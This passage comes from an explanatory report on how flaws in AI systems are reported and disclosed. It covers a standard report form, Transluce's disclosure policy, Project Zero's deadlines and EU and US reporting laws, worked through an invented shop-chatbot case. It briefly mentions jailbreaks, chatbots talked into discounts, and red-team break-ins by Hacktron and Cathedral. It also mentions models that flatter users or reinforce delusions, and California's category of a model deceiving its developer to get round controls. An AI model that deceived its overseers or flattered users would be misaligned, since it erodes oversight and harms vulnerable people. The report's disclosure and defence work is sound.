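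| Microsoft | AI flaws, rated on its own severity scale | Not recorded by Piao and colleagues |

These companies don't need to pay for every wrong answer. More than a billion people use AI, so a reward of even $10 for each hallucination would soon bankrupt a company. Piao and colleagues recommend dedicated safety reporting and monitoring for such problems, rather than asking vendors to put them in scope. That seems a reasonable minimum, as long as people who send careful evidence get an answer. A thumbs-down button may be the right way to collect complaints in large numbers, but someone who has run 1,000 tests should be able to reach an employee.

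These four companies also can't fix a flaw that comes from the shop's own instructions. Piao and colleagues recommend that businesses using another company's model either forward relevant reports to the developer, or name the AI services they depend on and direct finders to the right policy. The shop could do the latter with two sentences on its website.

### When several developers have the same flaw

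A flaw that affects more than one company, which Longpre and Appel call "transferable", takes more work to report. Anthropic's older disclosure programme, which closed in May 2026, asked finders to send a separate report to each organisation affected. Separate reports keep each company's information apart, but the finder has to learn every company's rules and may give up after the first form.

Developers could warn each other instead. Anthropic's 2023 document *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that model developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. In 2026, Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw.

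The proposal for a shared system came from a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, with 34 authors from universities, companies and nonprofits. Longpre and Appel, who summarised it, wanted finders to use a standard report and developers to offer rewards for a wider range of flaws. They also proposed a Disclosure Coordination Center to receive reports, send them to everyone affected and help decide when the public should hear about sensitive flaws.

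FLARE-AI (short for "flaw reporting for AI") is an open-source web form that implements the standard report and can send the finished report to several organisations. The proposed centre would still be needed to negotiate with companies when, for example, two of them want different publication dates. CERT/CC already does that kind of work for software vulnerabilities and can receive FLARE-AI reports.

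### How the form was designed

Before building the form, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing reporting systems, including those of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, security agencies and public databases of AI failures. The number of fields ranged from seven on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on a form from MITRE, an American nonprofit. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports. Only CERT/CC and Google asked whether the finder had published the flaw or planned to, although people who triage reports told the researchers that this information was critical for setting priorities.

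The researchers also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. Nine worked for AI developers and 14 were academics. The rest came from bounty platforms, incident databases and similar groups, mostly in North America and Europe. People who receive reports wanted the form to collect more detail, while those who write them wanted fewer questions. Longpre and colleagues settled on six required fields and up to about 30 in all, many of which appear only if earlier answers make them relevant.

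The form opens with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intent use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material, real or synthetic?

If the person answers yes to the last question, the form stops the report and directs them to the proper authorities, because even possessing or sending such material as evidence may be a crime. The form uses the answers to the other two questions to classify the report as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard.

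### One report for two developers

Suppose the student wants to know whether her worse discounts come from the shop's customer data or from the model behind its chatbot. She writes her own instructions for a shop assistant and gives them to two models from different developers, A and B. She runs 500 conversations with each model under one name and 500 under another, using the same invented purchase history throughout. Both models offer fewer discounts under the second name, so the shop's data can't be the only cause.

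With FLARE-AI she could fill in one report for both developers. The first six rows are the required fields.

| Field | The student's answer |
|---|---|
| Reporter identifier | A code, with her email address added by choice |
| System | A's model and B's model, with version numbers, both used through the programming interface |
| Classification | No known harm; no attacker needed; no abuse material (a hazard) |
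| Description | Both models offer discounts less often under the second name, although nothing else differs |
| Impact | Financial loss; unequal treatment |
| Time | 2 December 2026, 18:00 UTC |
| Frequency (optional) | Model A: 150 of 500 against 100 of 500. Model B: 140 of 500 against 95 of 500 |
| Steps to reproduce (optional) | The full instructions, both names, the purchase history and the model settings |
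| Severity (optional) | Low for one customer, high for society |
| Earlier reports (optional) | Sent to the shop on 20 November |

Longpre and colleagues require a reporter identifier but make contact details optional, so the identifier presumably doesn't have to reveal who she is. They separated severity for one person from severity for society after academics pointed out that some flaws look minor in a single conversation but become serious across millions. The flaw she is reporting is a good example, since losing one discount costs a customer only a few pounds.

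Her answer about harm is uncertain because she knows only that her invented customers got worse offers. If real customers paid more because of their names, the flaw has already caused harm and the report should describe an incident. Only the shop, or another business that uses one of the models, could check whether that happened. A developer that receives a report labeled "hazard" should not assume that nobody has been harmed.

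The form would then suggest recipients based on her answers, probably both developers and one or more public databases of AI flaws. She can choose among them, and the system sends the report by email or directly into the recipient's software. She can also download the report without sending it. By default FLARE-AI doesn't keep a copy. She would still have to write to the shop herself, because the list contains AI developers, agencies and databases and is unlikely to include a small clothes shop.

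The developers may find different causes and need different repairs. But each would know that a competitor's model behaves the same way, which would make her result harder to dismiss as an accident of one test.

Sending the same report to many recipients is riskier when the flaw helps attackers. If A fixed a dangerous flaw in a week and then published the details, B's users would be exposed until B finished its own fix, which might take three months. Each additional recipient could also leak the details. For such a flaw, the student should send the report only to the affected developers and perhaps a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and can submit it to a public database once the fixes are ready. Sharing a report about a biased discount early does much less harm.

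### What is known about the form's benefits

So far the evidence comes mainly from the design process. In sessions with early prototypes, security researchers reported real flaws they had already found. They pointed out confusing terms, missing "unknown" options and uploads with no space for an explanation, which Longpre and colleagues then fixed. Several organisations have also committed to receiving reports through the system.

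This shows that experts can use the form and that some recipients are interested. It doesn't show that the form leads more people to report flaws, gets reports to the right team sooner or helps companies repair anything faster. Longpre and colleagues list the effects on reporting rates, triage and coordination as questions for future research. They also cite studies in which disclosure by outsiders made software companies release security patches much sooner. Those results are encouraging, but a shared form won't make an unclear behavioural flaw as easy to repair as a faulty line of code.

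Researchers could easily run a fair test by giving 200 people the same set of known flaws and having half report them through FLARE-AI and half through the companies' own channels. They would then compare how many reports reach the right team with enough detail to act on. Following the reports until the companies fixed the flaws or closed the cases would be even better, but would require the companies' cooperation. The test should also include ordinary customers, because a form that works for security researchers may be too difficult for them.

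### Too many reports

The most serious worry about an open form is that it will attract too many reports. FLARE-AI accepts every kind of flaw, and one person can send a report to many organisations at once. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports differing only in a few words of a prompt could flood the system. If 1,000 people each sent a report to five recipients, staff would have 5,000 reports to read, which would take more than 800 hours at ten minutes each.

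Language models have already made the problem worse for security teams. In March 2026 Google stopped accepting AI-generated submissions to its reward programme for open-source software and asked for stronger proof, according to CSO Online's *Stop using AI to submit bug reports, says Google* (2026). ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026) reported that by May the Internet Bug Bounty, which rewards people for finding flaws in open-source software, had paused submissions. SecurityWeek wrote that the surge in submissions had overwhelmed some organisations.

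Companies would do better to ask for evidence they can check than to refuse all reports written with AI, which would exclude useful ones. Hacktron used Claude models to get into OpenAI's code, and its report was worth reading. A customer who writes poor English may also use a chatbot to explain a real problem. An AI-written report can contain invented numbers, but a company can rerun a behavioural test with little effort and reject the report if it can't reproduce the result.

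The standard format should help with duplicates, because software can group reports about the same model and similar behaviour before anyone reads them. But companies shouldn't simply delete the duplicates. Repeat reports of a security vulnerability usually add little, but when 50 customers report that a chatbot promised them refunds, the company learns that the fault is common, what wording triggers it and whom it may have to repay. One employee can investigate the whole group, as long as the company records who sent each report and replies to all of them.

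## How long to wait before publishing: Transluce's disclosure policy, 2026

The student who found that two developers' models offer fewer discounts under one name has reported it to both developers, but she still has to decide when to publish. Security researchers have fairly settled habits for this, but they developed them for flaws that attackers exploit and programmers can patch. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a policy that sets a time limit for such flaws and a much looser rule for problems in how models behave.

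### Deadlines in software security

CERT/CC normally publishes a vulnerability 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch exists. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, allows 90 days. Under its *90+30 policy*, if a company releases a patch in time, the team publishes 30 days after the patch, to give users time to install it. A patch on day 47 therefore means publication on day 77. If the company misses the deadline, the team publishes on day 90, though it may wait until day 120 if the company can deliver a patch within 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the company has seven days to patch it instead of 90.

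Google Project Zero (2019) explains in its policy FAQ why it sets deadlines. For over a decade, its researchers had let companies choose the publication date. Many repairs took more than six months, and some never came. Growing evidence also showed that attackers were finding many of the same flaws, so keeping them secret protected users less than companies assumed. After the team introduced deadlines, one company responded 40% faster and another doubled how often it released security updates. The team doesn't name either company, and other causes may have contributed.

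Companies usually meet the deadline. The team recorded 1,927 vulnerabilities between 2015, when it introduced the 14-day extension, and July 2025. Companies patched 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 during the extension. The team published the remaining 60 without a patch.

Project Zero has changed its rules several times. In 2020 it tried waiting the full 90 days even if a patch was ready sooner, partly to encourage more thorough repairs, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. It added the 30 days for installation in 2021. In July 2025, Willis (2025) announced a trial in which the team names the affected company and product within about a week of each report, along with the deadline but no technical details. Businesses that build on the product then know they may soon have a patch to pass on.

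OpenAI doesn't commit to fixed publication dates for flaws it finds in other people's software. Its September 2025 policy is to report them privately and usually to publish only with the recipient's consent. It may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are using the flaw or the recipient doesn't respond. This flexibility could help a volunteer project that receives 40 reports in a week, but a recipient who doesn't know when OpenAI might publish without consent has less reason to hurry. By OpenAI's standard, requilence was entitled to publish in July 2025, since OpenAI had sent him only an automatic reply in 47 days.

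### Transluce's rule for security vulnerabilities

Transluce treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if it meets three conditions:

- The flaw is clearly defined, and people widely agree that it is undesirable.
- Malicious people could exploit it to cause concrete harm soon, and it would help them significantly.
- A specific technical repair exists and is feasible.

The clothes shop's leaked order meets all three conditions. The security vulnerability category also includes a few severe weaknesses in a model's safeguards, such as a universal jailbreak, which works for many kinds of forbidden request. The third condition fits these poorly because a developer may not know how to stop a jailbreak. A strict reading would move the jailbreaks that are hardest to fix into the looser category. Transluce evidently doesn't intend that, since it gives universal jailbreaks as an example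 of a security vulnerability.

Transluce generally tells the developer about a flaw before publishing it. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally waits no more than 60 days to publish, unless both sides agree to a longer wait and the developer is trying in good faith to fix the flaw. The policy sets no minimum wait, so Transluce could publish soon after a quick fix, as Parameter did with the flaw it found in ChatGPT, or wait for weeks, as Hacktron did.

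A limit shorter than Project Zero's makes sense for a model that runs on the developer's own servers, but less sense for one that people have downloaded, because the developer can't repair their copies.

Transluce may also warn other developers whose systems could have the same flaw. By default, Project Zero does not share its reports with third parties, because it has seen sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. Transluce has more reason to share, because flaws often transfer between AI systems. According to MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, a finder may ideally need to tell a dozen or more organisations.

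### Case-by-case judgement for behaviour

Most of what Transluce studies falls under behavioural flaws, including manipulation, hate speech, and sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them. For these it decides case by case whether to publish and whether to tell the developer beforehand. It considers three factors:

- whether a specific repair is feasible, or the flaw is an unsolved scientific problem
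- whether the company is likely to make the repair within a reasonable window
- whether secrecy in the meantime would help or harm public safety.

On the last of these, Transluce points out that public knowledge may help consumers choose safer products without giving malicious people much help.

No single waiting period would suit both a chatbot that invents a refund policy and a model that flatters its users. But case-by-case judgement is easier to influence than a fixed deadline. Evaluators often depend on developers for access, and an evaluator that hopes to test the next model has a reason to accept longer delays. Transluce could reduce this worry by publishing, with each finding, the date it told the developer and its reasons for waiting.

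### Five exceptions

Transluce may withhold information that would do more harm than good if published, such as details that would help someone make a biological weapon. It may hold back some test prompts so that it can check later whether a developer has fixed the whole problem or only the published examples. It may also remove sensitive personal information.

The fourth exception allows Transluce to skip advance notice if a company has no reasonable disclosure policy with a safe harbour, or has repeatedly retaliated against testers. This protects Transluce and gives companies a reason to adopt a safe harbour. However, the company's customers, who didn't choose its legal policy, are at risk if attackers learn of a security vulnerability before the company does. Transluce could report such vulnerabilities through CERT/CC instead.

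The last exception covers binding agreements. Transluce may have to sign terms that prevent it from following its own policy in order to get privileged access. In that case, it promises to keep to the spirit of the policy as far as the terms allow. Evaluators with privileged access may therefore be less free to publish than those without it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was produced under such terms. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR, an independent evaluator, had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers whether they depended on the redacted evidence. These terms might be acceptable for protecting trade secrets, but they would be much worse if a flaw was hurting users and the company could remove the details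 they needed to protect themselves.

### The AEF-1 standard

Transluce designed its policy to comply with AEF-1, a standard whose full title is *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Under requirement 5.4, evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for vulnerabilities they discover in independent evaluations. Transluce's summary of the requirement doesn't specify a number of days, so another evaluator could presumably choose a different waiting period.

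The rest of AEF-1 mainly covers independence and openness. For example, a company must not control the organisation or finances of an evaluator testing its system, and evaluators must disclose possible conflicts of interest. The standard comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of evaluation organisations that launched at an event hosted by Transluce. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped develop the standard and follows it too.

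Evaluators therefore wrote the rules for their own work. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, objects that the standard covers whether an evaluator's staff currently work for the company but not whether they recently left it or are discussing a job there. He also argues that the standard can't address the influence a company has by controlling future access. These gaps matter for disclosure because an evaluator with something to gain from a company may agree too readily to delay publication.

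Enforcement is another weakness. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) see a growing consensus on the conditions that independent evaluators need, but little discussion of the institutions that would enforce them. In the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask companies to let evaluators publish their findings, subject only to time-limited redactions for a few purposes such as security and privacy. An evaluator could use that wording to negotiate better terms than METR had.

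### When secrecy helps users and when it hurts them

The argument for waiting applies when attackers could use the flaw and a repair is near, because publishing early would then give attackers an opportunity that a short delay would have denied them. The argument for publishing early applies when the flaw is already harming users and they could protect themselves if they knew about it.

Project Zero partly disputes the first premise. It argues that publishing a few unrepaired flaws does little to help attackers in the short term, because turning one of its reports into a working attack takes a lot of skill and work. It makes an exception for flaws that are easy to exploit. Many chatbot flaws are easy to exploit, since anyone who can copy a prompt can try a jailbreak. Publishing a chatbot flaw would therefore help attackers more than publishing a typical Project Zero report.

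The second premise fails if the company doesn't plan to fix the flaw. When a company tells Project Zero that it won't fix a flaw, the team publishes the details and treats it as an ordinary bug. The same should apply when a company dismisses a false answer as expected behaviour, because it can't reasonably deny that there is a flaw and also ask the finder to keep it secret.

Four examples show how the premises work in practice.

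| Flaw | Harming users now? | Could a warning protect them? | Would publication help people exploit it? | Is a repair near? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False refund policy | Yes | Yes, if it reaches them | A little | Yes, the same day |
| Biased ranking | Yes | Hardly | No | Perhaps months away |
| Chatbot that harms distressed users | Yes, severely | Mostly through other people | Only if it includes the prompts | Partly |
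| Bot that can be talked into discounts | No, the shop loses | Not needed | Yes | Yes |

The student should tell the shop about the false refund policy first, and publish if the chatbot is still giving it to customers two days later. Customers are buying coats because of the false policy and could check the written one if warned, but most of them will never read her blog. The shop can protect all of them by having a person handle refund questions the day she reports it.

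People harmed by the biased ranking could do little to protect themselves, even if warned. A woman who appears 40th in a recruiter's search can't move herself up the list. A warning would be more useful to recruiters, who can read further down, and to customers and regulators, who can pressure the company. Attackers would gain almost nothing from it, so the finder has no reason to wait after checking the facts.

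Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Science & Tech Spotlight*. Someone in a crisis may be unable to act on a warning about a chatbot, but a parent, school or doctor can, and they need to know which models are safer.

On 31 August 2026, four days after the date of its policy, Transluce published results for 77 versions of models from eight developers. The newest models reinforced users' delusions or mania in 2% to 36% of simulated conversations, depending on the model. The older GPT-4o, Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 did so in 69% to 82%. Differences that large could change which chatbot a school allows. A finder who publishes such results should leave out any wording that could lead a reader in distress to dangerous advice.

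The case for waiting to publish the discount bot's flaw is as strong as for many security vulnerabilities. Honest customers lose nothing in the meantime, publication would bring imitators, and the shop can quickly take discount codes out of the chatbot's control. If the tester can reproduce the trick reliably, the flaw probably also meets Transluce's three conditions for a security vulnerability. The conditions would then classify it correctly, even though most people would call it a problem of behaviour because it lies in what the chatbot says.

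### Comparing the harm

A finder can put the choice in symbols. Let W be the daily harm that a public warning would prevent, A the daily harm that attackers would add because of the publication, and T the number of days until the repair. Then:

benefit of publishing now = (W − A) × T

Publishing now is better if W is larger than A, and waiting is better if A is larger. T determines how much is at stake. The figures below are invented.

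| | Chatbot reveals strangers' addresses (security) | Chatbot promises false refunds (behavioural) |
|---|---|---|
| W, harm a warning prevents | £10 a day | £100 a day |
| A, harm attackers add | £2,000 a day | £10 a day |
| T, days until repair | 10 | 30 |
| Benefit of publishing now | −£19,900 | £2,700 |

For the refunds, suppose five customers a day each lose £60 and a warning reaches a third of them in time. The warning then saves customers £100 a day. The shop in this example is slow to make the repair. If it took one day, publishing now would gain only £90.

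The formula leaves out any effect of publication on the repair date. Suppose publicity made the shop fix the false refunds in 10 days instead of 30. Without publication, customers would lose £300 a day for 30 days, or £9,000. With it, they would lose £210 a day (£300, less the £100 that the warning prevents, plus £10 from opportunists) for 10 days, or £2,100. The benefit of publishing would rise from £2,700 to £6,900.

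Publishing the address leak early would do more harm than waiting, even if the pressure made the company fix it sooner. Suppose attackers who already know about the leak cause £20 of harm a day. Over ten days without publication, the harm would total £200, compared with £2,010 in a single day after publication.

Real finders can only guess at these numbers. A company that wants more time should give the finder its own estimate of how many people the flaw affects and a repair date. Money is also a poor measure of harm to someone in a mental health crisis, but the finder can make the same comparison by counting the people harmed.

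### What companies object to

Companies complain, with some reason, that early publication is an unfair surprise, since staff who first hear of a flaw from a journalist can't give customers accurate answers. But a company can prepare a statement in a few days, without a veto over publication or a finished repair. Buolamwini gave the companies in Gender Shades seven weeks' notice, which was more than enough time to prepare one.

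A better reason to give a company notice is that it may catch errors in the report, as requilence's false alarm showed. In the invented refund case, waiting five days would cost customers £450. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the report contains an error the shop would catch, and that a false alarm would cost the shop £10,000 in sales. Letting the shop check the report would then save £1,000 on average, which is more than the £450 cost of waiting. At £90 a day, a wait of more than about 11 days would cost more than it saves.

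The finder should therefore send the company the full results and say that it will publish them in about a week, or sooner if the harm is severe. SecureBio shows developers its reports before publication so they can point out confidential business information, but it doesn't let them remove unfavourable findings. It publishes corrections if it later discovers a mistake. Before publishing, the finder should correct any real errors the company identifies, but it shouldn't delay publication if the company doesn't answer.

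Companies also worry that readers may try the flaw themselves, and that less careful testers may call a security hole "behavioural" so that they can publish it at once. The finder can reduce the first risk by withholding the exact prompts and publishing how often the flaw occurs, though this makes the result harder for outsiders to check. Transluce chose openness for its mental health evaluation and released more than 50,000 transcripts. The decision to publish at once should depend on whether attackers could use the flaw, whatever the tester calls it.

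### AI makes flaws easier to find

Long windows depend on attackers not finding the flaw before it is published, and AI makes them more likely to find it. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security company Calif found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and another company, Wiz, independently found and reported both. If two companies can find the same flaw independently, attackers may find it too.

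This reduces A in the comparison above and increases the harm that goes on during a quiet window, so the case for a long wait gets weaker. A falls because it counts only the harm that attackers add by reading the publication, and attackers who would have found the flaw anyway don't need the report.

Small hints may become more useful to attackers as well. Project Zero has argued that naming a product with an unrepaired flaw doesn't materially help attackers, because all complex software has flaws. That was a safer assumption when finding one took an expert months. OpenAI now warns that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability". Attackers also already study patches to work out what was wrong, and with AI they may need only a small part of the 30 days that Project Zero gives users to install them.

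But companies and volunteers may need more time because they will have more flaws to repair. OpenAI expects significant findings like those in PHP to increase sharply, and the response to the PHP flaws took two months. OpenAI's plan for critical flaws in widely used software gives some organisations early access to prepare defences. The people responding would revisit the timetable if the flaw leaked, attackers began to use it or the repair stalled. OpenAI has asked maintainers and researchers how long the windows should be. Legal deadlines for reporting to authorities may also apply, whatever timetable the finder and the company agree on.

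AI mostly removes the reasons to wait before publishing behavioural flaws. Transluce simulated its conversations and scored them with automated judges, so a developer can check a report by rerunning a sample overnight. Models also change quickly. By the time Transluce ran its mental health tests, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were no longer available in their developers' consumer apps, so it couldn't test them as most people had used them. A finding held back for 60 days may describe a model that the chatbot's users no longer have.

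## When a report starts a legal deadline: the EU Cyber Resilience Act and other laws

Transluce and Project Zero choose how long they wait before publishing, but legislators have set deadlines for what a company must tell the authorities. One of the shortest is 24 hours, under the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), which covers the security of hardware and software sold in the EU. Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but its reporting duties began on 11 September 2026. An outsider's report rarely starts the 24 hours by itself, because the company must also have evidence that someone has misused the flaw.

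### Which AI products the Act covers

The Act covers hardware and software that connect to a device or network. It also covers remote processing that a product needs in order to work, if the manufacturer designed it or had it designed. A company that markets a product under its own name counts as the manufacturer, even if another company built the product or customers get it free.

The Act generally does not cover software that runs on a company's servers and that people use only by visiting a website, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). This excludes many chatbots, including the one on the clothes shop's website. If the shop also offers a phone app with the chatbot inside, the Act covers the app. It also covers the order-fetching program on the shop's server, as remote processing, if the app depends on it and the shop had it built. A chat service that another company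 designed for general use would not count as the shop's remote processing.

By the same reasoning, the Act probably doesn't cover ChatGPT in a browser, but it probably does cover the phone app and the servers behind the app. It could therefore cover a flaw in a login system shared by the browser version and the app, even if the finder only used a browser.

The European Commission published guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026. The guidance isn't binding, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the authorities that enforce the Act to look to it.

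### Why a private report doesn't start the clock

Manufacturers have to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe incidents that affect the product's security. A vulnerability counts as actively exploited only if there is "reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it" without the system owner's permission. Article 14 defines severe incidents broadly, including any that could weaken the product's protection of sensitive or important data. The Act's preamble describes them more narrowly, as incidents in the manufacturer's development, production or maintenance, such as an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel for security updates.

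A researcher's private report usually describes neither an actively exploited vulnerability nor a severe incident. According to the Act's preamble, vulnerabilities found through good-faith testing should not be subject to mandatory notification. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that even a very serious vulnerability doesn't have to be reported until there is reliable evidence of exploitation.

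Parameter reported its ChatGPT flaw five weeks after the duties began. It had tested the flaw only on its own accounts. So even if the Act covered the affected feature, OpenAI had no exploited vulnerability to report unless its records showed that someone else had used the flaw.

Hacktron's break-in happened before the duties applied, but it would be harder to classify under them. Access to OpenAI's internal code is close to the preamble's example of a severe incident, and the preamble's exemption for good-faith discoveries mentions vulnerabilities but not incidents. A company in OpenAI's position today could report voluntarily, which Addleshaw Goddard suggests considering when an event's classification is unclear.

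Several kinds of evidence could start the deadline. The shop's logs might show an unknown account using the flaw to collect orders, or criminals might offer the stolen orders for sale. The evidence may also come from the researcher, if she finds an intruder's program already running on the server.

The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes aware of exploitation or a severe incident. Under the Commission's guidance, that is when an initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that either has occurred. The manufacturer therefore has to assess a researcher's message promptly, but the 24-hour deadline starts only if the assessment finds one of the two.

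### Deadlines and recipients

| Report | Actively exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Fuller notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other mitigation becoming available | Within one month of the fuller notification |

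The early warning can be short. The company says that it has a reportable event and names the EU countries where it knows the product is available.

The company sends each report once, through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The report normally reaches ENISA and a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) at the same time. The company reports to the CSIRT in the country where it makes most of its decisions about product security. A company without a base in the EU uses the country of its authorised representative or, failing that, of its main importer, its main distributor or most of its users.

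The CSIRT then passes the report to its counterparts in the other countries where the product is available. It may delay this in exceptional circumstances, for example while the finder and the company are still coordinating disclosure. The option to delay partly addresses the concern that a list of unrepaired flaws will spread across Europe and leak.

The manufacturer must also tell affected users about the exploited vulnerability or severe incident and, where necessary, what they can do about it. If the manufacturer is too slow, the CSIRT may tell them instead. So a company that has agreed to a 60-day disclosure window with a finder must still inform users once attackers are using the flaw.

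Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Micro and small businesses can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline, but they still have to send the warning.

Outsiders can also use the platform, but for them reporting is voluntary, according to ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)*. If an outsider reports active exploitation, the CSIRT has to inform the manufacturer without undue delay. A finder whose emails go unanswered therefore has another way to reach the company, and the company would find it hard to claim that nobody had told it.

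### Personal data and the 72-hour rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has a lower threshold because a breach can happen without an attacker. If a company accidentally shows one customer's personal data to another, it must notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, the company must also tell the people whose data it exposed. Britain kept the 72-hour rule after leaving the EU.

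Under the GDPR, an outsider's report can start the 72-hour deadline for notifying the regulator of a data breach almost at once. The European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 9/2022 give the example of someone who tells a company that he has received another customer's data and provides evidence. The Board considers that company clearly aware of a breach. If the evidence is less clear, the company may investigate briefly before the 72 hours begin.

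A screenshot from a chatbot is weaker evidence because the chatbot may have invented the order. The shop can check that quickly, so a long investigation is not justified.

The GDPR also has no general exemption for good-faith researchers. Cathedral's agents reached business contacts in Anthropic's sales systems. According to Orrick's summary of the Commission's guidance, a manufacturer's own HR and customer-management systems don't count as remote processing under the Cyber Resilience Act. If the contacts included people protected by the GDPR, Anthropic would still have had to consider whether to notify a data protection authority. A tester who views little data and deletes it promptly makes harm less likely, which can remove the need to notify.

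### Serious incidents under the EU AI Act

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to covering behavioural flaws. It requires the provider of a high-risk AI system, such as one used for recruitment, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority of the country where they happened. A serious incident can be a death or serious harm to health, serious damage to property or the environment, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It can also be a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, such as the ban on sex discrimination at work.

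The provider has to report once it has established that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have done so. It must normally report within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, but within 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or disruption of critical infrastructure.

Providers of hiring tools don't face this deadline yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For another year, people who find bias in a hiring tool will therefore have no incident-reporting law to cite. Even then, the duties will generally cover tools already on the market only after their design changes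 significantly. The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duties, by contrast, already apply to older products.

The largest general-purpose models have separate rules, which the Omnibus did not postpone. If a developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, the AI Act presumes the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must track and document serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The Act sets no deadline in days, but under a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, a first report is due within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. For a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, the limit is five days.

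### California, New York and the Federal Trade Commission

The American state laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose models, cover much rarer events. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU figure. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it within 24 hours to a suitable authority, such as the police.

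The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- access to, changes to or theft of model weights without permission, resulting in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

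A researcher who gets a model to explain how to make a weapon has found a dangerous flaw, but if nobody has used the instructions, it probably isn't a critical safety incident under SB 53. The law requires the state to let members of the public report these incidents, so an outsider with evidence of one doesn't have to rely on the developer to report it.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, and both laws cover frontier developers, but the RAISE Act gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state instead of SB 53's 15 days.

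The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can by contrast investigate unfair or deceptive business practices and demand a company's records long after the events. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

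A company that receives one of these demands may have to produce old emails from outsiders and explain what it did about them, but the demands don't create a deadline for reporting the next incident. An investigation is not a finding that either company broke the law.

### Three reports under these laws

Suppose the clothes shop operates in the EU and a customer reports that its website chatbot showed her a stranger's order. The shop has to consider whether it must file a GDPR notice. If the leak also affects the shop's app and the shop finds from its logs that a thief exploited it, the shop must also file reports under the Cyber Resilience Act. Reports under the two laws go to different recipients, and their deadlines may start running on different days. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a proposed single entry point for EU reports would combine the channels but leave the thresholds and deadlines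 as they are.

The second report goes to a company that makes a hiring tool. A researcher sent the tool invented CVs that were identical except for the name, and it ranked those with women's names lower. Nobody gained access to data they shouldn't have seen, so neither the GDPR's breach rule nor the Cyber Resilience Act applies. From December 2027, Article 73 of the AI Act may apply, but no real applicant lost a job in the researcher's test. The provider would have to check whether the tool had treated real women the same way and whether this broke discrimination law. An employer that identifies a serious incident in its own use of the tool will have to inform the provider and the authority immediately. Discrimination law already applies to employers, even without an incident report.

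The man with the worn coat sends the third report, about the refund the shop's chatbot falsely promised him. Nobody attacked the chatbot or exposed personal data, and the chatbot is not a high-risk system. The promise may cost him money, but far too little to count as serious harm to property.

| Report | Reporting duty | Who reports to whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's order shown on the website | GDPR, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk | The shop, to the data protection authority; also to the stranger if the risk is high | 72 hours after becoming aware; the stranger without undue delay |
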